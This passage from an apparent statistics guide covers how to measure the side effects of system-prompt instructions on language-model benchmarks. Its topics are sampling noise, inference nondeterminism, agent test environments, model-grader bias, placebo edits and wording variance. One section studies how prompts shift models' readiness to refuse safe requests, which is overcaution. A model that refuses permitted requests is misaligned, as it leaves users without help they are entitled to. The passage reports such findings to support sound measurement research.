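The average of these values estimates the interaction, and its standard error comes from their spread over the questions, with clustering where needed.

Checking whether the prompt effect is significant at each temperature cannot replace testing the difference between the two effects. Suppose the effect is −3.0 ± 1.5 points at a temperature of 1 and −1.4 ± 1.5 at 0.3. Only the first is significant, but if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 1.6 ± 2.1 points, which is compatible with no interaction between prompt and temperature.

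Interactions also require more data than simple effects. If the prediction variance at both temperatures is the same as in the 500-question example, prediction noise alone gives an interval of ±4.1 points for the interaction at K = 1 and ±1.3 points at K = 10. These intervals widen if the interaction varies from question to question.

Published comparisons often find that temperature by itself matters little. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge. The share of fully recalled answers changed by at most 0.46 points, and no McNemar test came close to significance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature zero and the vendors' recommended settings for any of eleven models. These comparisons kept the prompt the same, so they are only weak evidence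 about interactions between temperature and the prompt. Temperature could still change the score under prompt B without changing it under prompt A.

Several providers no longer let users choose the temperature for some models. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, as Opus 4.7 did. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts. A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that describes a similar restriction for GPT-5 mini.

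When a model's temperature cannot be adjusted, the evaluator should leave it unset, record the exact model and the date, and average more answers to reduce prediction noise. This has little effect on the main question, because users of the same service get the same setting. Results from another model with an adjustable temperature do not show how this one would behave. The evaluator can instead test for interactions with settings that are still available, such as how much effort Claude Opus 5 spends on a task, which Anthropic lets users choose.

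### Changes in variety without a change in the average

An instruction can make answers more or less varied without changing average accuracy. How this affects a product depends on whether it uses one answer or combines several.

Take an invented benchmark of true-or-false questions. Under prompt A, the model has a 60% chance of being right on every question. Under prompt B, the chance is 80% on half the questions and 40% on the other half. Average accuracy is 60% under both prompts, but the prediction variance of a single score falls from 0.24 to 0.20 because the model repeats itself more under B. The two prompts compare as follows:

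| How the score is computed | A | B | B minus A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Majority vote of 5 answers | 68.3% | 63.0% | −5.3 |
| Majority vote of very many answers | 100% | 50% | −50 |
| At least one of 5 answers right | 99.0% | 96.1% | −2.9 |

A majority vote corrects occasional errors but not errors that the model makes most of the time. Under B, accuracy on half the questions has fallen below 50%, so voting makes the score on those questions worse. A single-token answer at temperature zero behaves like the majority vote of very many answers. A test at that setting would therefore show a 50-point side effect that users who get one answer at a temperature of 1 would not see in their average accuracy.

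Repeated sampling can also erase or reverse a difference in average accuracy. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. Majority voting over enough answers brings both to 100%, which removes the 30-point difference. In another example, one model has a 10% chance on every question, while a second always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But if a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, the first model eventually solves every question with repeated attempts, while the second still solves only half.

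The evaluator should score answers in a way that matches how the product uses them, and choose the scoring method before seeing the results. For a chatbot that shows one answer, the score is the average over K sampled answers. For a coding tool that writes five programs and keeps one that passes the tests, the score is the chance that at least one of the five is right. With 20 answers per question, the evaluator can estimate that chance by averaging over all possible groups of five, which is less noisy than using one group.

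## Variation from servers, graders and test environments

The standard errors so far assume that chance affects each question, or each cluster of questions, separately. But a busy server, a tight memory limit or a grader that gives long answers higher scores can shift all the scores under one prompt in the same direction. Adding questions or answers does not average out a shared shift, so the evaluator has to design the test to prevent it.

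### Different text at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, identical prompts can give different text because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 4 to 1,000, the result rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its probabilities from huge numbers of such sums, so adding in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

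Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from September 2025, traces the changes in order mainly to batching. A server processes several users' requests together and splits long sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how many other people are using the service at that moment. The post rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because repeating one matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time.

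The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". That difference could change the rest of the answer, as a different random draw could. When the lab switched to programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the fixed order raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, another program for running models, so evaluators with their own hardware can get repeatable runs.

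Hardware and number formats also affect scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With numbers stored in the common 16-bit format BF16, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, and 1.0 point on MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.1 points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. In BF16, more than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers diverged at some point across the combinations, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format. In one case, the most likely next word was "know" on one setup (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" on another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know").

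For a comparison of prompts, this variation behaves much like prediction noise. It affects answers separately, there is no obvious reason for it to favour A or B, and a paired standard error computed from the actual scores already includes it. Yuan and colleagues argue that rounding also adds variance when answers are sampled at random. With 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, average accuracy varied between setups with a standard deviation of up to 1.9 points. But if the variance within questions averages 0.1, sampling 480 answers would by itself produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Rounding may therefore mostly replace one random draw with another. Repeatable software helps with debugging, but it has the same limitation as a fixed seed.

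### Agents and their test environments

Small differences can grow more in agent tasks, where a model uses tools over many steps. One changed token can lead to a different command, and the output of that command becomes part of the model's next input.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation for any pairing of model and harness. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

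Prediction noise should produce gaps of about this size. One model, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the value that Wang's U-shaped distribution of success probabilities predicts for 500 tasks. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If prompts A and B are run once each, a three-point gap between them is 1.4 standard errors, even if the claim covers only these 500 tasks.

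Agent benchmark results can also vary less than this. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate web pages, ran 278 tasks twice with the same software and model endpoint. Pass rates differed by at most 1.4 points between the runs, though two runs per model are too few to measure the variation well.

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the results of 18% to 46% of 50 repeated tasks varied, depending on the model. Tasks with a recorded success tended to do worse on repetition and tasks with a recorded failure tended to do better, so the average hardly changed. An evaluator who checks for a side effect by rerunning under prompt B only the tasks that passed under prompt A will therefore see a drop even if the instruction does nothing. To avoid this, both prompts need fresh runs on all the tasks.

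The test environment can shift scores systematically. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one Claude model under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, and the loosest had no limit. Removing the limits raised the success rate by 6 points (p < 0.01) and cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks.

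The gain had two causes. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but success did not change significantly because most of the crashed tasks would have failed anyway. Above that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agents could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, so the benchmark itself had become easier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each.

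Differences of this size would hide many side effects if A and B ran under different limits. Even under equal limits, an instruction to test code thoroughly might make an agent run out of time or memory more often. The resulting drop in score would be a real effect of the instruction under those limits, but it might disappear in a product with looser ones. The evaluator should therefore use limits close to the product's and record why each attempt failed. Discarding crashed attempts would bias the comparison if the instruction changes how often tasks crash.

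### Random errors by model graders

Evaluators often use another language model as the grader, or judge, for open-ended answers, but it can give different verdicts when it grades the same answers again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models repeatedly compared the same pairs of answers at a temperature of 1 and changed their verdicts about 14% of the time. On one reasoning task, the rate for GPT-4.1-mini was 56%. The most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

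If these errors are independent and no more likely to help A than B, they widen the error bar without shifting the estimate. Let G be the variance that grading adds to the paired difference, and suppose the grader scores each answer R times. The standard error is then

SE = √((D + P/K + G/(KR))/n)

where D and P are again the data variance and prediction variance of the difference. In the 500-question example, D was 0.02 and P was 0.11. If G is 0.05, one answer per prompt graded once gives a 95% interval of ±3.7 points. Grading the same answers five times narrows it only to ±3.3. Sampling five answers and grading each once narrows it to ±2.0, because new answers reduce both kinds of noise. Regrading makes sense mainly when new answers are expensive, as with long agent tasks.

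### Grader preferences that imitate a side effect

Systematic grader errors are more dangerous than random ones. The measured effect equals the true effect plus the grader's average error under B minus its average error under A. These errors cancel if the grader is equally harsh on every answer, but not if it prefers some feature that the instruction changes. Suppose a grader adds 2 points to a quality rating for every extra 100 words, whatever they contain. A request for brevity that cuts answers from 400 to 200 words will then appear to lower quality by 4 points, even if the shorter answers are just as good, and further sampling or regrading will make that false result look more certain.

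*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 requests, and a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer. The baseline answers also came from GPT-4 Turbo, so that model scored 50% by definition with the standard prompt. It scored 22.9% when asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Sampling 805 requests gives a standard error of at most 1.8 points, so chance cannot explain these shifts. Some of the drop to 22.9% may reflect useful detail that the concise answers left out, but the win rate cannot show how much.

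Dubois and colleagues then used a regression to estimate the win rate if both answers had been equally long. After this correction, the concise and detailed prompts scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction removed most of the apparent loss from brevity, but left a loss of 8 points that could reflect lower quality or remaining bias. If an instruction shortens nearly every answer, the regression also has little data on answers of equal length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions could still move another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%.

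The direction of the bias can depend on the grader. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content. In some pairs, one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was padded to about 2.8 times the length. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the first-named kind of answer minus the share for the other:

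| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

With most of these graders, an instruction to avoid markdown would therefore appear to make responses worse. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The length scores come from 50 pairs, so the small negative values for Claude and GPT-4o could be due to chance.

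*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found much less length bias. Across 21 graders, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But the paired answers came from different models and differed in quality as well as length, so the low correlation does not rule out a preference for padding. Soumik's pairs are more relevant to evaluating a brevity instruction, though all of that study's graders are from 2025 or earlier.

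A model grader can be consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated its verdicts, yet favoured answers in one position by 12.5 percentage points. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays several times each and concluded that repeated grading makes a biased score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

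### Standard errors that omit the choice of grader

The choice of grader also adds uncertainty if a claim is meant to hold for more than one grader. Messing calls the usual standard error naive because it treats the grader and the wording of its instructions as fixed. In applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

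On 141 responses from the safety benchmark AILuminate, differences between three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. A further 16.7% came from graders disagreeing more on some responses than on others. The wording of the grading prompt by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

More data can make naive intervals less trustworthy. Messing had three graders judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, using each of five grading prompts. Intervals from a single grader and prompt contained the average over all 15 combinations reasonably often with 100 pairs, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra pairs narrowed each interval around its own combination's result, which differed from the overall average.

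Messing proposes averaging over several graders and grading prompts. For AILuminate, using three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, and a design 120 times as expensive would cut it by only 5% more. These figures describe average scores, so they probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two prompts, where a grader's general leniency cancels. Disagreement between graders about the instruction's effect remains, and an evaluator can measure it by computing B minus A separately for each grader. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the graders share, and four of Soumik's five graders strongly favoured markdown.

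### Running and grading A and B together

Suppose an evaluator runs all of A on Monday and all of B on Tuesday, and conditions on each day shift the whole score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two days' shifts then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the true 95% interval cannot be narrower than about ±2.8 points, however many questions there are. The usual formula does not account for this because it includes only variation between questions.

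The evaluator can solve most of this problem by interleaving the prompts, sending each question under A and B close together in time so that slow periods and outages affect both alike. The order within each pair should be random, because if A always went first, B might benefit from files or cached data left by A's run. Each attempt also needs a clean environment. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates change with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect, and recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days. If every session includes both prompts, this also shows whether the difference between them holds under different conditions.

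Interleaving requires a fresh run of A rather than a baseline from last month. Hosted services can switch a model name to a new version without notice, so the evaluator should pin exact versions of both the tested model and the grader where the provider allows it. In Sunkavalli's study, all five changes of grader version shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a scale of 1,000. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays would have caught four of the five changes. A and B should also run with the same processors, memory, time limits and number of simultaneous tasks.

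The grader should be blind to which prompt produced each answer. It should receive the user's question and the answer, but not the system prompt containing the instruction or a label such as "new prompt". If it compares two answers side by side, each prompt's answer should come first half the time. Blinding works less well against preferences for length or style, because both remain visible in the answers. Where possible, the evaluator should use a measure that ignores style, such as whether a program passes its tests. Otherwise, the evaluator can pad or reformat some answers without changing their content and check how much the grades change.

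Regrading a random sample shows how noisy the grader is. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, GPT-4o mini graded 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting intervals were about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models' scores. Regrading also shows how often individual verdicts change when the instructions stay the same. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) added criteria to a grader's instructions, 26.9% of the outcomes changed, but that was only 6.7 points more than when the grader repeated the grading with unchanged instructions.

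To detect bias, someone other than the original grader must regrade the answers, preferably people who do not know which prompt produced which answer. They should grade the answers to both prompts on the same sampled questions. Suppose the model grader's scores show an effect of −4 points across all 500 questions. On a random 100 of them, its scores show −4.5 points and the human scores show −0.5. The model grader therefore overstates the loss by about 4 points on the sample, and subtracting that error brings the overall estimate to about zero. The correction has its own standard error. If the disagreement about the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 questions give an estimate of the bias to within about ±3 points, which is enough to detect a four-point bias but not a one-point one.

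## Telling the instruction's effect from the effect of any rewording

Enough data can show that a model scores lower with an instruction than without it, but not that the instruction's meaning caused the drop. Adding the instruction also makes the prompt longer, changes its wording and moves the text that follows. If a remark about the weather in the same place would have lowered the score just as much, the drop has little to do with the instruction's meaning.

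### Versions of the same instruction

A developer can ask for brevity with "Be brief", "Keep your answers short" or many other sentences. "The effect of asking for brevity" has a single value only if all of these have the same effect. Epidemiologists call this assumption treatment variation irrelevance, meaning that the outcome doesn't depend on which version of a treatment someone gets. The assumption is safe for two packs of the same tablet but not for "losing weight", because dieting and surgery can affect health differently.

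Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that prompt edits violate the assumption, because models also react to rewording that keeps the meaning. An evaluator can therefore limit the claim to one exact sentence, show that the effect is stable across wordings, or estimate an average over wordings. Yang and colleagues also compare the edit of interest with harmless edits.

### Placebo edits

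A placebo edit is a change to the prompt that should not matter. The comparisons below run from the least to the most strict:

| Comparison for the instruction | What differs from prompt A | What it shows if the instruction has a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A again | Only the random draws | Adding the instruction changed something |
| A plus an irrelevant sentence | The draws and some extra text | The change is larger than that particular sentence causes |
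| A with a paraphrase that alters as many tokens as the instruction does | The draws and an equal amount of wording | The change is larger than rewording of that size causes, so the meaning probably contributes |

For a score such as accuracy, the evaluator can compare the instruction with a placebo by applying a paired test directly to B and P, where P is the score with the placebo edit. The instruction's excess effect is (B − A) − (P − A), which equals B − P. If the instruction lowers accuracy by 3 points and the placebo lowers it by 2, the evaluator has to detect a difference of 1 point. As with temperatures, a significant difference between B and A but not between P and A is not enough to show an excess effect.

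İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, sets a two-step rule for small coding models that retry failed programs. Information about the error must first improve results over a baseline without it, and then over a placebo with the same layout but no useful content. On 40 hard problems, the models solved 10 with the real error information and 12 with the placebo. Without the placebo, a researcher could have attributed a gain from the layout to the error information. İşcan adds that the result doesn't show that the error information and the placebo are equivalent.

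### Gender swaps compared with paraphrases

Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, choosing questions for which the patient's gender is clinically irrelevant. When they swapped the gender words, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, changing the same share of tokens, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% flip rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.038), so gender may have had some effect of its own there, though one much smaller than 7.4%.

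They also re-examined MedPerturb, a study that had found models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical cases. Two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions about the care of 100 patients. The edits swapped or removed gender words, added uncertain phrases such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful. They compared these edits with matched paraphrases on five measures of change, which gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple tests, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

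The other 115 results are only weak evidence that the edits have no effect of their own. If an edit and its paraphrase each flip 10% of the answers independently, the difference between their flip rates on 100 cases has a standard error of 4.2 points, so the edit's flip rate would have to exceed the paraphrase's by about 11 points to pass the corrected threshold.

Comparing the answers only with repeated samples from the same prompt would have led to very different conclusions. Yang and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and found that the shift exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, the shift did not significantly exceed the effect of paraphrasing on any of the five measures. Some of this drop may come from the tests themselves, since the two comparisons used different statistics and the paraphrase comparison was stricter.

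The method can still detect a real effect. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far too consistently to be chance. Yet for the larger model, gender swaps changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The models usually favoured one profession so strongly that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer.

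Flip rates miss such shifts because they count only changed answers. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" remains the most likely answer. Measures that compare the probabilities on each question detect the change. One such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for the 8-billion-parameter model was not significant (p = 0.093), but the excess divergence was (p = 0.00002). Calculating the divergence requires next-token probabilities, so it is unsuitable for long answers and unavailable for many commercial models.

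Neither measure shows the direction of a change, which limits another of the paper's results. In 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a test for discrimination in decisions about people, changing a profile from white to Black raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average. None of 14 such demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. But these tests compared only the size of the changes, so they could not distinguish a shift of +1 in every scenario, which favours one group, from a shift of +1 in half of them and −1 in the rest, which does not. An evaluator looking for lost accuracy should therefore compare the scores under B and P, which shows the direction of the change, and use flip rates or divergence as additional evidence.

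### The choice of placebo

One objection is that the result depends on which harmless edits the evaluator picks, and Yang and colleagues' data support this objection. As a second placebo, they put "A family member came with me to the appointment" before each case. Compared with this placebo, both uncertain and colourful language had significant effects on both models. On one question, colourful language flipped the smaller model's answers 26 percentage points more often than this placebo did, and 17 points more often than a matched paraphrase did. The gender edits had no significant effect compared with either placebo.

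The added sentence was a small edit, while the style edits typically affected more than half as many tokens as the case contained. Larger edits can raise the flip rate. On one question, the smaller model's rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. But matching paraphrases to a large edit can set the baseline too high, because heavy rewording can make symptoms sound more or less serious and so have a real effect of its own. Very large edits are also hard to match. When the target was above 20% of the tokens, 153 of 196 paraphrases fell short.

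Yang and colleagues regard matched paraphrases as one reasonable choice among several and argue mainly that some comparison is necessary. That is sound advice if the claim states which comparison was used. Saying that an instruction's effect is "larger than prompt sensitivity" is too vague to check, unlike saying that it is "larger than the effect of a matched paraphrase."

The closest placebo for an added instruction is another added sentence with the same length, position and tone. Several placebos are better than one, because any single sentence may have an effect of its own. *TEMPER* (2026), which rewrote quantitative problems in emotional language, shows how several placebos can narrow down the cause. Neutral paraphrases of the same length changed the accuracy of 18 models by only about 1% on average, in no consistent direction. Archaic and bureaucratic versions caused no drop either,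 so an unusual style was not the cause. Disgusting details without emotional words lowered accuracy by roughly 3.5 points.

### Controls for prompt length

Yang and Fan (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, used a length control on Skills, which are files of instructions that developers add to a coding agent's prompt. They tested 117 pairings of a Skill with a suitable web project, three times each. As a placebo, they used a Skill for unrelated technology whose length was within 5% of the original's. The table shows changes in the share of tasks solved within two attempts, in percentage points:

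| Model | Relevant Skill minus no Skill | Irrelevant Skill minus no Skill | Relevant minus irrelevant Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |

Yang and Fan conclude that length distracts Claude and Qwen, while the content misleads DeepSeek and GPT-5.1. The evidence is better for Claude and Qwen, whose losses from the irrelevant Skill were significant. GPT-5.1's total loss had an interval of −3.4 to +0.5 points, so there may have been no loss. The irrelevant Skill also adds instructions for the wrong tools, so its effect may not come from length alone.

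A loss caused by length is still a side effect of adding the instruction. Users of Claude Sonnet 4 would have been better off without the average Skill, whatever the reason. B − A is therefore the right comparison for deciding whether to keep an instruction, and the placebo helps the developer decide how to repair it. A shorter wording may help if length causes the harm, but if the content causes it, the developer has to ask for something else.

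Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, used a length control to explain a gain. They gave the small model Qwen3-4B four system prompts on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark of tool use:

| System prompt | Average input length (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 | 22.9 |
| Default, written twice | 452 | 23.6 |
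| Stronger prompt with two added instructions | 302 | 36.0 |
| Stronger prompt with all four added instructions | 448 | 37.5 |

Each score comes from a single run, and Liu and colleagues found that the random seed alone could move multi-turn scores by about 3 points. The differences of 0.7 points between the default prompts and 1.5 points between the stronger ones could therefore be noise. The gap of about 14 points between two prompts of almost equal length is too large to be noise, and averages over several runs gave a similar gap, 22.7 compared with 37.2. Length does not explain the gain, but the added instructions may not explain all of it, because the full stronger prompt, as printed in the paper, also asks for tool calls in a different format.

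Repeating a prompt is an imperfect placebo because repetition can strengthen its instructions. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), a second copy of an instruction raised the pass rate on an automatic check for required features from 90.2% to 93.2%. Accuracy stayed at 60.21%, based on 6,300 answers per condition.

### Several wordings of one instruction

Testing one instruction sentence supports a claim only about that sentence. Several wordings must be tested to support a claim about asking for brevity in general, just as several coding tasks are needed to support a claim about coding in general.

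Suppose an evaluator writes J wordings of the instruction and samples K answers per question with each, plus JK answers per question under A. Let W be the variance of the average effect from one wording to another. D is the data variance of the effect averaged over wordings, and P is the prediction variance of the paired difference. The standard error for the effect of the instruction in general is then

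SE = √(W/J + D/n + P/(nJK))

If some wordings suit some questions better than others, the formula needs another term, divided by nJ. K appears only in the last term, so more answers per question cannot reduce the wording term W/J. More questions cannot reduce it either.

In the 500-question example, D was 0.02 and P about 0.11. If the average effects of different wordings have a standard deviation of 1 point, W is 0.0001 and the intervals are as follows:

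| Wordings (J) | Answers per question and wording (K) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±3.7 |
| 1 | 10 | ±2.5 |
| 1 | 100 | ±2.3 |
| 5 | 2 | ±1.8 |
| 10 | 1 | ±1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | ±1.4 |

One answer to each of ten wordings gives a narrower interval than 100 answers to one wording. The table treats W as known, but in practice the evaluator must estimate it from the results, which is impossible with one wording and imprecise with a few.

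Ignoring W can produce many false positives. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had models play shoppers and judge messages from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers. They wrote 50 messages with the same meaning, split them into two halves and compared the halves as if they advertised different products. Under some settings, standard paired tests at a 5% threshold found a significant difference in more than 80% of trials. A wording that appeals to one simulated shopper tends to appeal to the others, so adding shoppers only made quirks of wording more likely to come out as significant.

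Their remedy is a clustered permutation test that treats each wording as a cluster. To test an added instruction, an evaluator could pair each wording with a placebo sentence and swap the labels within pairs. The test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level. This minimum probably explains part of why Helm and Priebe detected real preferences more often with 20 wordings and five repeats than with five wordings and 20 repeats.

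*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends at least three paraphrases as a routine check. This may expose a fragile result, but it gives only a rough estimate of W. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) separates the effects of wording from sampling noise by running the same 150 tool-calling cases with five reruns and four harmless variants of the prompt. An evaluator can use this design to estimate how much scores move without any new instruction.

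### Readiness to refuse and ability to judge

An instruction can change how readily a model refuses requests without changing how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. Discriminability, d′, is higher when the model separates the two kinds of request better. The criterion, c, measures response bias and is lower when the model refuses more readily.

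Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe and 10% of safe requests under A, and 90% and 20% under B. In both cases d′ is 2.12, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.22. A benchmark of safe requests would show a 10-point loss of helpfulness, and a benchmark of unsafe requests would show a 10-point gain in safety. Both changes are real, but the model is no better or worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

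In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of clarity with three wordings per level. After allowing for the other factors, the priority accounted for 28.6% of the remaining variance in the criterion and 8.0% of that in discriminability. Clearer prompts made the models refuse more readily but had no significant effect on discriminability.

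The study used nine wordings per priority, so its results depend much less on one sentence than those of most prompt comparisons do. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritise refusing than when told to answer directly, but they all received the same wordings, so their agreement is not 13 independent confirmations. The clearest prompts, which added rules for uncertain cases, were also longer than the vague ones, and the study had no placebo of equal length. The automatic labels also contain errors, since a human rater agreed with them on only 68.6% of 105 responses.

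### Refusals, cut-off answers and missed answers

A benchmark that records only "right" or "wrong" counts every unusable answer as wrong, so an instruction can appear to reduce ability when it has changed something else. For example, a model told to play a lawyer might decline medical questions, and a request for detailed explanations can push answers past the length limit. Gupta and Tanwisuth point out that standard evaluations often count a clarifying question as a refusal.

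Errors in automatic scoring can make accuracy vary widely between prompt wordings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another model read and graded the full answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On mathematics problems, however, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model grader's.

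Human graders confirmed that changing the template usually didn't change whether an answer was right, though it did so more often on hard questions. They gave all 12 answers to a question the same verdict for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions they checked and 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

To separate these problems from lost ability, the evaluator can give each answer one of several outcomes. In the 500-question example, the 15 missing right answers might break down like this:

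| Outcome | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 385 |
| Wrong | 92 | 90 |
| Refused or asked a question | 2 | 4 |
| Cut off by the length limit | 3 | 3 |
| Scoring program found no answer | 3 | 18 |

Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer should then read the 21 answers that the program missed. If 2 of the 3 under A and 14 of the 18 under B are right, the totals become 402 and 399, and the effect shrinks from −3.0 to −0.6 points. The evaluator should also check a sample of the answers marked wrong, because a program can extract the wrong part of an answer without reporting a failure. For cut-off answers, running both prompts again with a higher limit shows whether the model would have reached the right result.

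Whether a missed answer counts as harm depends on the product. A person reading the answer won't care that it lacks the expected label, but software that needs the label will fail. In that case the instruction has a real side effect on format, and the developer can fix the format without worrying about the model's reasoning.

Leaving out unusable answers or crashed attempts would bias the comparison. If a model stops attempting 50 questions that it used to get wrong, its accuracy on the remaining questions rises even though it solves no more than before. The main score should therefore include every question, with the rate of each kind of failure reported beside it.

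## Statistical power and the smallest effect a test can detect

A non-significant result may mean that an instruction is harmless, or that the test was too small to detect the harm. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size if that effect exists. In the 500-question example with one answer per prompt, a true drop of 3 points would be significant in only about 46% of evaluations, so a team that reported every non-significant result as "no measurable loss" would miss the drop more often than not.

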